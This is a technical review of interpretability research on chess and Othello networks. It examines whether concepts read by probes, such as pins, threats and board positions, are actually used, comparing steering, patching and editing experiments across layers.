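In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. The experimenter has to play each move and run the network again to get these ratings, so they don't show that the network had found the solution in the puzzle position itself. In that position, the value head gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles, so it largely agrees with the policy head. The evidence that the network has found the solution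 comes from the middle layers and the interventions.

### Used but outweighed

Suppose the log odds of a sacrifice against a quiet move are the sum of two contributions. Look-ahead adds 2 in both of two positions, while a preference for safety subtracts 1 in the first and 3 in the second. In the first position the total is +1, so the sacrifice has a probability of 73% and the network plays it. In the second the total is −1, so the probability of the sacrifice is 27% and the network plays the quiet move.

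Erasing the look-ahead information lowers the probability from 73% to 27% in the first position and from 27% to 5% in the second. The log odds fall by 2 in both, but the chosen move changes only in the first. Look-ahead contributes equally in both positions, but other factors outweigh it in the second.

| | Can a probe read it? | Does erasing it change the move's odds? | Does erasing it change the move chosen? |
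|---|---|---|---|
| Used and decisive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Used but outweighed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unused | Yes | No | No |

A researcher who erases a concept and counts how often the top move changes will mistake outweighed information for unused information. In a forgotten puzzle, the right move isn't the network's top choice, so erasing the information that supports it can't displace it. Researchers who only watch the network play would make the same mistake, because the network fails the puzzle just as it would if it ignored the follow-up. This weakens the case for treating failures as evidence that a concept is unused, as with the useless cells in Hex. Even when a failure loses the game, the network may have used the concept and then overruled it.

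Measuring log odds avoids this error but doesn't show whether the information decided the network's move or was outweighed. A count should therefore report both measures. It should also include positions the network gets wrong, because a sample of solved puzzles, like the one Jenner and colleagues used, contains no cases where look-ahead is outweighed.

The newer Leela network may be another case. In the position Lin and colleagues studied, the queen can give checkmate immediately, but the policy head assigns this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace this ranking to features that put too much weight on defending against threats near a pawn.

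A network trained to imitate people is harder to classify. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They chose positions where it blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats and king safety, averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating setting. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move scores, and the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

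That jump shows only that the best move can be decoded at low settings, because Maia-2's final layer is linear, and retraining it to output the best move amounts to training a linear probe for that move. Steering is better evidence that weak play hides knowledge, because it leaves the original final layer in place. When Jiao and colleagues strengthened features related to the relevant concepts, the share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. The original network can therefore respond to these features at low settings. It would take an erasure experiment to determine whether the features contribute at their normal strength but are outweighed by something else, as in Leela, or have almost no effect until amplified.

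## Steering chess networks along evaluation terms and pins

Pushing a chess network's activations along a concept's direction can change its output even if the network doesn't use the concept. In one study of a chess transformer, changing a direction for pins had a smaller effect than changing a control direction. In another, steering Leela along directions for Stockfish's evaluation terms made it better at puzzles, but the way the researchers computed those directions guaranteed some effect on its moves.

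### Pins

A piece is in an absolute pin if it stands between its own king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen, so that moving it off the line would leave the king in check, which the rules forbid. Pins are well suited to testing whether a network uses a concept that can be decoded from it, because they have an exact definition and clear consequences. For example, a pinned knight may appear to defend a pawn, but it can't recapture if the opponent takes that pawn.

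*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, looks for absolute pins in a transformer that Google DeepMind released in 2024. The network has 270 million parameters and learned from Stockfish's evaluations to play at grandmaster level without search. Its input is a position and one legal move, and it predicts which of many narrow ranges, or buckets, contains the player's chance of winning. Running it on every legal move and taking the best prediction gives the recommended move. The researchers could therefore measure both the predicted bucket and the recommended move.

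Pins are decodable: a linear probe detected them much better than probes on the raw board, on an untrained network, or trained on random labels. The researchers then took the difference between the average activations with and without a pin and patched along that direction, which clearly changed the value predictions. Researchers who stopped there would probably have reported that the network uses pins.

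Two further checks made that conclusion doubtful. The researchers built a placebo direction for a broader concept, a king standing on the same line as a bishop, rook or queen. Every absolute pin includes such an alignment, but an alignment with two pieces in between is not a pin. When the researchers steered by the same amount along each direction, the placebo had a larger effect than the pin direction, even though the two were nearly at right angles. They also scored every legal move after the intervention. The recommended move rarely changed, although the predicted bucket changed much more often.

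The paper counts random-direction controls among the evidence that can overstate a direction's effect on behaviour. As in the two-number example, steering a large network along a random direction barely changes what the later layers use. A direction computed from real positions lies where the activations vary, and later layers have learned to respond to much of that variation. Directions for many properties of the board would therefore affect behaviour more than a random direction would.

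The placebo result means that a large effect on the value is not evidence that the network uses pins in particular, though it could still use the pin direction. Alignment matters even without a pin, because an aligned king is open to discovered checks and future pins. The later layers might also add both concepts into one estimate of danger to the king. If the output were p + 2a, where p encodes pins and a encodes alignment, the network would use both, even though the two directions would be at right angles and alignment would have twice the effect.

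Interventions change the predicted bucket more often than the recommended move because they can shift the predictions for all moves together. Suppose the buckets are one percentage point wide, and the network gives two moves winning chances of 61% and 54%. An intervention that lowers every prediction by two points changes both buckets, but the first move is still better. The recommended move changes only if the intervention affects some moves more than others, as most real pins would.

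The recommended move may still be a strict test of whether the network uses pins. The network scores only legal moves, so it doesn't have to compute that a pinned piece can't leave the line on this turn. Pins matter mainly for evaluating later exchanges, and in many positions the best move is the same with or without the pin. Pins come close to counting as unused along this direction if use is measured by the recommended move. If it is measured by the value, their use is undetermined, because steering along the direction changes the value, but nobody has shown that this effect involves pins.

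Patching had its largest effect at a different layer from the one where the probe read pins best, both in this network and in a 9-million-parameter version. Intervening only where a concept is easiest to read could therefore miss most of its effect. The mismatch also bears on *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), which probed the 270-million-parameter network for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. Accuracy was around 80% to 85% in the early layers with its best method, and typically 50% to 65% by layer 15. The paper concludes that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. But the study included no interventions, and the network may have used the concepts early on and then discarded them, as AlphaZero perhaps does with threats.

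### Stockfish's terms in Leela

The steering experiment in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which recovered most of the forgotten puzzles, starts from the network's move probabilities and involves no probe. For a Stockfish term c, such as king safety, the researchers first compute how much the network's moves tend to change it:

preference = Σ π(m) × (c after m − c before m)

Here π(m) is the probability the network gives to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. If the network gives 70% to a quiet move that raises king safety by 0.4 pawns and 30% to a sacrifice that lowers it by 0.6, its preference for king safety is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10.

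They then compute the gradient of this preference with respect to the activations after a given layer, meaning the direction in which a small change raises the preference fastest. Averaging over 10,000 positions from engine games and over all 64 squares gives one vector g for each term and layer. Steering adds a multiple of g to the activations h of every square:

h′ = h + α · n · g / ‖g‖

The number n is the average length of an activation vector at that layer, and α, which ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, sets the steering strength. At α = −0.5, steering shifts each square's activations by half the average length, which is a large change.

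Without steering, Leela solved 88.6% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Steering at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats raised this to 92.4%. In each of 200 random splits, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, so the gain does not come from picking the best strength after the fact. At a strength of α = −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer without steering, so steering does more than restore answers that a middle layer had ranked first.

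The researchers tested 31 terms and classed four as safety-related. Opponent threats, own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king reached between 91.8% and 92.4% at their best layers. Own king safety helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%. Other terms also did better than the average of 50 random directions, but their effects were smaller and less consistent across layers. The researchers attribute these weaker effects to correlations between terms about particular pieces and the kinds of moves common in puzzles.

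#### Why the directions had to work

A small step along g raises the preference, on average, by an amount proportional to the length of g. This is true of any term with a non-zero gradient because of how the direction is defined. The method doesn't test whether the activations encode the term. Stockfish computes c from the board before and after each move, and the gradient measures only how the move probabilities depend on the activations.

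A network could have one activation that raises the probability of every capture and no activation that encodes threats. Captures often remove an attacking piece, so the gradient for opponent threats would point along the capture activation. Steering along that gradient would change how well the network's moves deal with threats, and a researcher might conclude that the network uses a threat concept it doesn't have.

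The researchers checked whether a general push towards forcing moves could explain the steering effect. They measured how well each term separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves in a position. Terms that separated them better also tended to steer better, with rank correlations of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the overall solve rate. The researchers fitted a line to the 27 terms outside the safety group. Three of the safety terms steered better than the line predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the other terms' typical deviation from it, while own king safety was only slightly above it. Such a push therefore does not explain the whole effect, although some other property of the moves might.

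Random directions are an even weaker control here than in the pin study. The gradient targets the activations the policy is most sensitive to, and a random direction mostly misses them. A proper control would apply the same formula to a property unrelated to chess strength, such as whether a move lands on a dark square. Its gradient would also shift the move probabilities by construction, so any further advantage of the threat direction would have to come from something about threats. The 27 other terms partly serve as such controls, and comparing against them gives better evidence that safety matters more than most properties of a move.

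The improvement in puzzle-solving was not guaranteed, since the gradients came from ordinary engine games and did not use puzzle solutions. The experiment is good evidence that Leela's policy puts too much weight on safe moves in these puzzles. It does not show whether the network does this through anything that a probe for Stockfish's threat term would detect. The paper states that the terms are stand-ins, because nobody knows how the network represents safety, and that its method measures preferences rather than representations.

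The layer where steering works isn't necessarily where the network stores the concept. Steering the opponent's king vulnerability at layer 2 reached 92.1%, almost as high as the best setting at layer 13, although it lost more puzzles that Leela had solved before (186 against 129). In the forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered, the odds of the right move stayed close to their usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. The steering worked mainly by weakening a reversal that happens much later in the network.

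### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce an effect through activations that normally play no part in the decision. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x from input to output through three activations:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first activation is disconnected, meaning that it changes with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

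We now run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the disconnected activation h₁ with the dormant activation h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. Patching along the mixed direction spreads this difference equally over both, so the activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for x = 5, even though the patch didn't change the third activation, which normally determines the output.

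Patching either activation alone would have changed nothing, because the output ignores the first and the second is the same in both runs. Patching along the mixed direction changes the output because the difference between runs in the first activation alters the second, which affects the output. If a concept were decodable only from an activation that the output ignores, it would be unused, but this kind of patch would make it look used. Such errors lead to underestimates of the share of unused concepts.

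#### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using sentences such as "When Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". The correct next word is "Ann", and earlier work had found that the model predicts it partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for directions that, when patched from a sentence with the names in the other order, would make the model prefer the wrong name. The search used gradient descent on the model's output, so it favored any direction that shifted the prediction toward the wrong name.

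They searched both the residual stream, which carries the signal, and the hidden activations of an MLP, a processing step that follows attention in each layer. Earlier work had found no significant contribution to this task at that point in the network. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions can't affect the output.

| What the researchers patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
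|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main later heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The first column measures log odds, and a figure above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Patching along the MLP direction removed nearly half of the preference for the right name, but most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output was removed. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

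The MLP could in principle hold two signals about name order that normally cancel, and the patch might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same would have to be true of almost every MLP that lies between two communicating parts of a network. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned signal about name order, so this is strong evidence that the search can create an effect instead of finding one.

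#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. Their example is the third activation in the copying network, which is the direction (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that can influence the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. This test would therefore classify the one activation that carries the signal as an illusion.

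The arithmetic depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, which restores the copying network's full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make their example worse, but here it removes the problem. The test still fails because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 after the same treatment, since the network has a single output and only one direction can influence it. The copying network clearly illustrates how the effect arises, but the proposed test can't detect it there. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 dimensions can influence the output, so the test has a better chance of detecting it.

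Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success in log odds, because an intervention that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the preference by that measure without noticeably changing the output. They take the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues prefer log odds because several parts of a network often share a task, and interventions on three parts that each remove half of the preference would together reverse it. The two groups largely agree on the data. Wu and colleagues flipped about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

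The warning still applies, despite the reply, when deciding whether a network uses a concept. Whatever the effect is called, a network can't normally pass on a concept through an activation that stays constant on real inputs. A patch that switches on such an activation changes more than the concept's encoding.

The pin study's directions are less prone to this problem than directions found by searching for an effect, because a difference in averages has no component along an activation that never varies. Leela's steering directions are more prone to it. In the copying network, the gradient of the output is (0, 2, 1), and a small step along it gets four fifths of its effect through the dormant activation. A gradient direction can still be faithful. In GPT-2's residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found a gradient direction that clearly separated the two name orders in ordinary sentences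 and closely matched the direction from their search. The corresponding check in Leela would be whether activations along the threat direction rise and fall with actual threats in normal games.

A component can also have a real effect but be mislabeled. *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, the last of three posts about one attention head in the chess model Maia-3, withdraws an earlier reading based on causal evidence. The head had seemed to detect knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Probes designed to distinguish the possible explanations showed that it mostly suppresses pointless knight moves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that successful control leaves feature identification "as a separate question".

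### Controls for a claim of use

A convincing test of whether the DeepMind network uses pins would need five things:

1. **Matched positions.** The pin direction should come from pairs of positions with the same king and the same attacking piece on the same line, where only one position has a pin. Otherwise the direction can pick up alignment.
2. **Natural values.** The experimenter should patch in values that occur in real positions, and check that activations along the direction vary with pins in ordinary games. Patching the whole layer should push the output the same way.
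3. **Placebos made by the same method.** Directions for alignment, and for irrelevant properties of the board, should come from the same calculation and have the same size as the pin direction. Random directions can serve as an additional minimum.
4. **Separate data for choosing settings.** The layer and strength should come from one set of positions and the result from another. The placebos should get the same choice of settings, because the best of many layers will look good by chance.
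5. **A prediction about particular moves.** The experimenter should state in advance which moves should gain or lose, and report the effect on their values as well as on the recommended move.

The fifth control best separates pins from alignment. In a position where a pinned knight is the only defender of a pawn, capturing the pawn is safe because the knight can't recapture. If the network uses the pin, erasing it should lower the value of that capture and leave the values of unrelated moves roughly unchanged. A direction that lowers the value of every move would fail this test, however many buckets it flipped. The alignment direction could have the larger overall effect and still fail, in which case the pin direction would better explain how the network values the capture.

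## Board positions inside models trained on move transcripts

A transcript of a chess or Othello game lists the moves but does not show the board, so a reader has to replay the game from the start to work out which moves are legal. Several researchers have trained language models only on such transcripts and then used a probe to recover the board position from the activations. Most of them also edited the position inside the network, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. A 2026 study of 24 chess models concluded instead that most of them do not use the probed board to predict moves, but it probed only the last layer, where edits in other networks have little or no effect.

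### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times, so the move that filled a square does not determine who owns it now.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and 512 activations per move, and was trained only to predict the next square from the squares played so far. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this accuracy, since a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves (a quarter of all games)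 had an error rate of 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network and about 26% wrong on an untrained one, so training had produced what looked like a non-linear representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the labels were the problem. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When they relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy.

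A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. A linear probe can't compute this combination of ownership and turn, just as it can't compute from the pieces alone whether only one player has a queen.

The linear probe for black-and-white labels scored 75%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares such scores with what a predictor could achieve from the placement of discs alone, without working out any flips. Its figures imply that such a predictor would label about 80% of squares correctly, so the black-and-white probe does worse. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%.

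### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the decoded board by changing one square. They adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe decoded the new board, and repeated this at every layer from the fourth to the last. If the network uses the board, its N highest-ranked moves should be the N moves that are legal on the edited board. The error count adds wrong moves to missing ones, so each mistake counts twice. The average was 2.68 without an edit and 0.12 with one, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

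Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer.

These are unusually demanding tests of use. Flipping one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, and the experimenters knew in advance which ones. A direction that merely disturbed the network would not produce the right set of legal moves. The experimenters also chose the edits only to change the probe's reading, not to produce particular moves, unlike in the direction searches that Makelov and colleagues criticised. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) later repeated the experiment on networks trained on two games with different rules. Probes fitted to one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes.

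The network may not rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a rough rule might work nearly as well as using the board. Editing the board representation still worked in this phase, lowering the error count from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may start with a rough rule and use the board to correct it in later layers.

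Some features that a probe can read from an Othello network respond less well to editing. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a network on games in which players favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. Editing it could change the top move but never fully reversed the preference. A probe for the favoured corner still reached 93% on a network trained on ordinary random games, where players have no favourite, presumably because discs pile up in one part of the board. Its training gave that network no reason to track favourites, and the probe could work them out from the position.

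### Chess from transcripts

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the experiment to real chess games. The networks were trained on transcripts of 16 million Lichess games, processed one character at a time. The larger, 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% on an untrained network.

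Karvonen identified the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations to simulate removing it from the board. The network then chose five moves in each of 5,000 positions. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal without that piece from about 40% to 92%. The share was lower without the edit because the network usually moved the missing piece.

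The edit does more than suppress moves from one square; it also affects how the network moves other pieces. After the edit, 92.0% of moves were legal on the edited board but only 85.4% were legal on the original one. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving onto the empty square. The unedited network made almost no moves that were illegal on the original board.

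Karvonen also tested whether the network represents the players' skill, which never appears on the board. A probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with about 70% on an untrained network. Karvonen then computed a skill direction by subtracting the average activations in weak games from those in strong games. When the network played Stockfish's weakest setting from positions reached by 20 random moves, adding this direction to its activations raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9%. The rise is better evidence than the fall that the network uses the direction, because almost any damage makes a network play worse. From the normal starting position, adding the direction raised the win rate by only three percentage points. Karvonen suggests that random openings resemble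 weak play, so the network predicts weak moves unless its estimate of the players' skill is raised.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) repeats the piece-removal experiment in a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. The "88% success rate" in its abstract is the average probability that the network gives to moves legal on the edited board, rather than the share of edits that succeeded. That probability was 0.888 after the edit and 0.41 without it. The network's top choice stayed the same 0.05% of the time with the edit and 98.75% of the time with a random vector of the same length. The pin study showed that random vectors are a weak control, but here the probability on legal moves provides a second check.

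The effect can be quite specific. After White's king's pawn and Black's queen's pawn had each advanced two squares, the network gave a 76% probability to White capturing Black's pawn. The researchers then edited the activations to represent a position where Black had advanced the king's pawn instead, blocking White's pawn. After the edit, the network gave a 76% probability to a move by White's queen's pawn and almost none to moving the blocked pawn.

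| Study and game | Edit | Measure | No edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Othello | Flip a disc | Wrong and missing moves | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nanda and colleagues, Othello | Flip a disc | Wrong and missing moves | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, Othello | Empty a square | Wrong and missing moves | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Karvonen, chess | Remove a piece | Chosen moves that are legal | 40.5% | 92.0% |
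| *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, chess | Remove a piece | Probability on legal moves | 41% | 88.8% |

### Twenty-four chess models

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether chess models ever break the rules. They trained 24 networks, each with 12 layers and 768 activations, using six collections of games and training four networks on each. Three collections held random legal games, and three held games played by people or engines. In each group of four, one network learned to predict the next move and another learned to predict all legal moves. The other two learned the same tasks while a linear board probe was trained alongside them on the last layer.

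In ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time. But an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke illegal replies found mistakes in all 24 networks. It succeeded in 97% of attempts against a network trained on 10 million random games. This is strong evidence that a network can have a high rate of legal moves without having learned the rules.

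The researchers also concluded that the boards their probes extracted have "no causal role" in move prediction in most of the networks. They inferred this from separate pieces of indirect evidence, without editing any activations.

#### Attacks on the probed board

If a network relies on the board that the probe decodes, positions where the probe makes errors should lead to illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity built an opponent that always played the legal move that maximised the probe's error. This opponent did increase the probe's error, but against the network trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games, it caused an illegal move in only 54% of games, while an opponent that played at random caused one in 67%.

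Those totals are misleading, partly because they include cases where the network wrongly declared the game over. Games against the random opponent also averaged 107 moves after the opening sequence, compared with 44 against the opponent that targeted the probe, so the random opponent had more than twice as many chances. Many of the networks also break down after move 150, the length of the longest training games, and games against the random opponent are more likely to get that far.

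The paper's own breakdown by type of failure greatly weakens the claim that attacking the probe works no better than a baseline. In the same network, the attack on the probe forced an illegal move in 13.4% of games, while random play forced one in 9.3%. The attack forced more illegal moves than random play in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games, though in one of those 11 the difference was only 0.1 points. These results do not establish that the networks use the board, because positions that confuse a probe may be unusual in other ways.

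#### Nearly orthogonal gradients

Balogh and Jelasity next compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probe's error, and the other is the direction that would most increase the error in predicting moves. If both tasks used the same information in the same way, the gradients should point in similar directions. The average cosine distance between them, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles, ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 across the 24 networks. The researchers inferred that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

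Two directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Their cosine has an average size of about

√(2 / (768π)) ≈ 0.029

which corresponds to a distance of 0.971 or 1.029, depending on the sign. The measured values are thus close to what almost any pair of unrelated directions would give. An average near 1 could also hide gradients that agree in some positions and oppose each other in others. Chawla and colleagues supply a useful warning about reading too much into right angles. In a network trained on Othello and on a copy of the game with scrambled square names, the two sets of probe directions had a cosine of about 0.03, no higher than chance. After a single rotation of the whole set, the cosine rose to 0.98, so the network had stored the same board twice at an angle.

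Even exactly orthogonal gradients would be weak evidence about whether the model uses a concept, because the probe and the move predictor both read the last layer. Suppose a middle layer holds (b, 0), where b is 1 if White has a bishop on its starting square and 0 if not. Later layers use b to compute m, the score for moving that bishop, and store m in the second position. Each layer adds to what it receives, so b remains and the last layer holds (b, m). The probe reads b and the output reads m, so their gradients are orthogonal even though the model used b to compute m.

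An experimenter can remove the bishop by setting b to 0. Doing this in the middle layer changes m, and the network stops predicting bishop moves. Doing it at the last layer has no effect, because m has already been computed. The network depends completely on b, but the gradient comparison would show two independent tasks.

Balogh and Jelasity could have tested the last layer directly with very little computation. The move predictor is linear, so adding α times a probe direction w to the activations changes the move scores by α × Uw, where U holds the predictor's weights. Computing Uw for each piece and square would show which moves the edit would favour. If the changes in the scores were negligible, the board would count as unused at the last layer by this report's definition.

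#### Illegal moves on the probed board

The last comparison checks whether the illegal moves produced by the attack on the probe are legal on the board the probe decoded. If the network had based its moves on an incorrect board, its illegal moves should often be legal on that board. The paper's caption and text define the published share in opposite ways, and only the caption's definition, the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, fits the researchers' conclusion. By that definition, the share was 26% to 58% for networks trained on 500,000 games, but only 2% to 19% for those trained on the three largest collections. An incorrect board therefore explains few of the mistakes in the better networks.

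A network could represent the board accurately and still make illegal moves, just as a chess player can see every piece and overlook a pin. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types, and only two of them, moving a piece that is not there and moving an opponent's piece, clearly imply that the network has the board wrong. The most common types included moving a piece that cannot legally move, for instance because it is blocked or cannot answer a check. A network with an accurate board would make these errors if it applied the rules badly.

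The share also depends on the probe's accuracy. A perfect probe always decodes the true board, where no illegal move would count as legal, so the share would be zero whether or not the network used the board. Some of the jointly trained probes were nearly perfect on ordinary games.

#### Training the board into the last layer

With 500,000 random games, adding the board task in joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 84% to 98%, but the rate of legal moves went from 96.3% to 96.1%. With 10 million random games, the probe reached 100%, and the legal-move rate changed by no more than 0.01 points. If a more accurate board representation at the last layer led to better moves, the legal-move rate should have risen.

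The result is consistent with a network that ignores the board, but also with one whose middle layers already tracked the position well enough to choose moves, so that the extra training only made later layers carry it forward in a form the probe could read. The labels make the second explanation more likely than it first seems. Balogh and Jelasity used one probe for both players' turns and labelled pieces as black or white. In Othello, this approach made an almost perfect linear encoding look poor. The problem should be smaller in chess, because pieces keep their colour and usually stay near their own side. But without joint training, Balogh and Jelasity's probes for the three largest collections were right on only 84% to 93% of squares where there was a piece or the probe reported one. Karvonen avoided the problem by training separate probes for White's and Black's turns. Probing the middle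 layers with and without joint training would distinguish the two explanations.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to edit

Several researchers have edited one layer at a time and compared the results with probe accuracy. They agree that editing works best at earlier layers than probing does.

| Study and network | Most accurate probe | Most effective edit | Late edits |
|---|---|---|---|
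| Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*; Othello, 8 layers | Layers 6 to 8 | Middle layers | No effect in the last two layers |
| Baldwin; Othello, 8 layers | Layer 6 | Layers 4 and 5 | Less accurate |
| Karvonen; chess, 8 layers | Layer 6 | Layer 5 | No better than no edit at the last layer |
| *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*; chess, 12 layers | Layers 7 and 8 | Layers 3 to 7 | Worse after layer 7 |

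Hazineh and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with activations that their probe would read as a different board. They then checked whether the move scores came to resemble those for that board. The probe was 99.5% accurate at the last two layers, close to its best, but edits there did nothing. Karvonen's figures trace the whole curve in chess. The share of legal moves after a single-layer edit was 7.7% at the first layer, climbed to 85.5% at the fifth and fell back to 42.5% at the eighth, about the same as without an edit. (Karvonen's text calls the fifth layer "layer 4", apparently counting from zero.)

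Edits to early and late layers fail for different reasons. An early edit changes a board that the network has not finished computing, and later layers can restore the original from the list of moves. Li and colleagues saw this when they flipped a disc at the fifth layer and a probe on the next layer showed it flipped back. They had to repeat the edit at later layers to make the change last. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives a similar account, in which several layers build the board and several use it, so a probe can read the board from one layer, but controlling it may require edits to more than one. A late edit fails because the network has already worked out its moves, as in the example with the bishop. The board is still readable in late layers, and a later section explains why.

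The most drastic experiment, Baldwin's, overwrote all 512 activations for the latest move with numbers computed from another game's board, which destroyed everything else stored there. When the overwrite came after layer 4 or 5, the network still gave most of its probability to moves that were legal on the other game's board. Overwrites at later layers worked less well because they also wiped out the partly computed moves.

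The gap also appears outside games. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network that predicts routes through a city, and reports near-perfect decoding of intersections at layer 18. Changing the network's encoded position once, at layer 11, redirected its next move in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% for random intersections. That edit used differences between average activations. Edits using directions taken from a probe worked in at most 59% of tests, so a poor choice of direction can hide the network's use of a concept even at a suitable layer.

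Hazineh and colleagues found that a one-layer Othello network makes legal moves about 95% of the time and that a linear probe recovers roughly 91% of its board, but that editing the board does not change the network's moves. This does not clearly show that the board goes unused, because the network's only layer is also its last and nothing follows the edit except the output. The gradient comparison has the same limitation. The layer has two steps, attention and then further processing, and an edit between them would show whether the second step uses the board. A network with four layers and one attention head responded to edits much as the eight-layer network did.

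### How much of the conflict the layer explains

The choice of layer fully explains the orthogonal gradients, which would appear whether the network used the board at layer five or never used it. It may also explain why joint training failed to improve play. It explains the other two results less well. The attack on the probe looked weak mainly because of how the researchers counted failures, and illegal moves on a correctly read board may come from poor use of the rules. None of the evidence contradicts the editing experiments, which tested middle layers or several layers together.

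Differences between the networks are a poor alternative explanation. Balogh and Jelasity trained four of their networks on the same Lichess games that Karvonen used. The network in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* is the same size as these networks, with 12 layers and 768 activations, and splits moves into the same kinds of tokens. Edits to that network worked well up to layer 7 and then became less effective. Balogh and Jelasity's best networks are unlikely to behave very differently, although those trained on only 500,000 games might.

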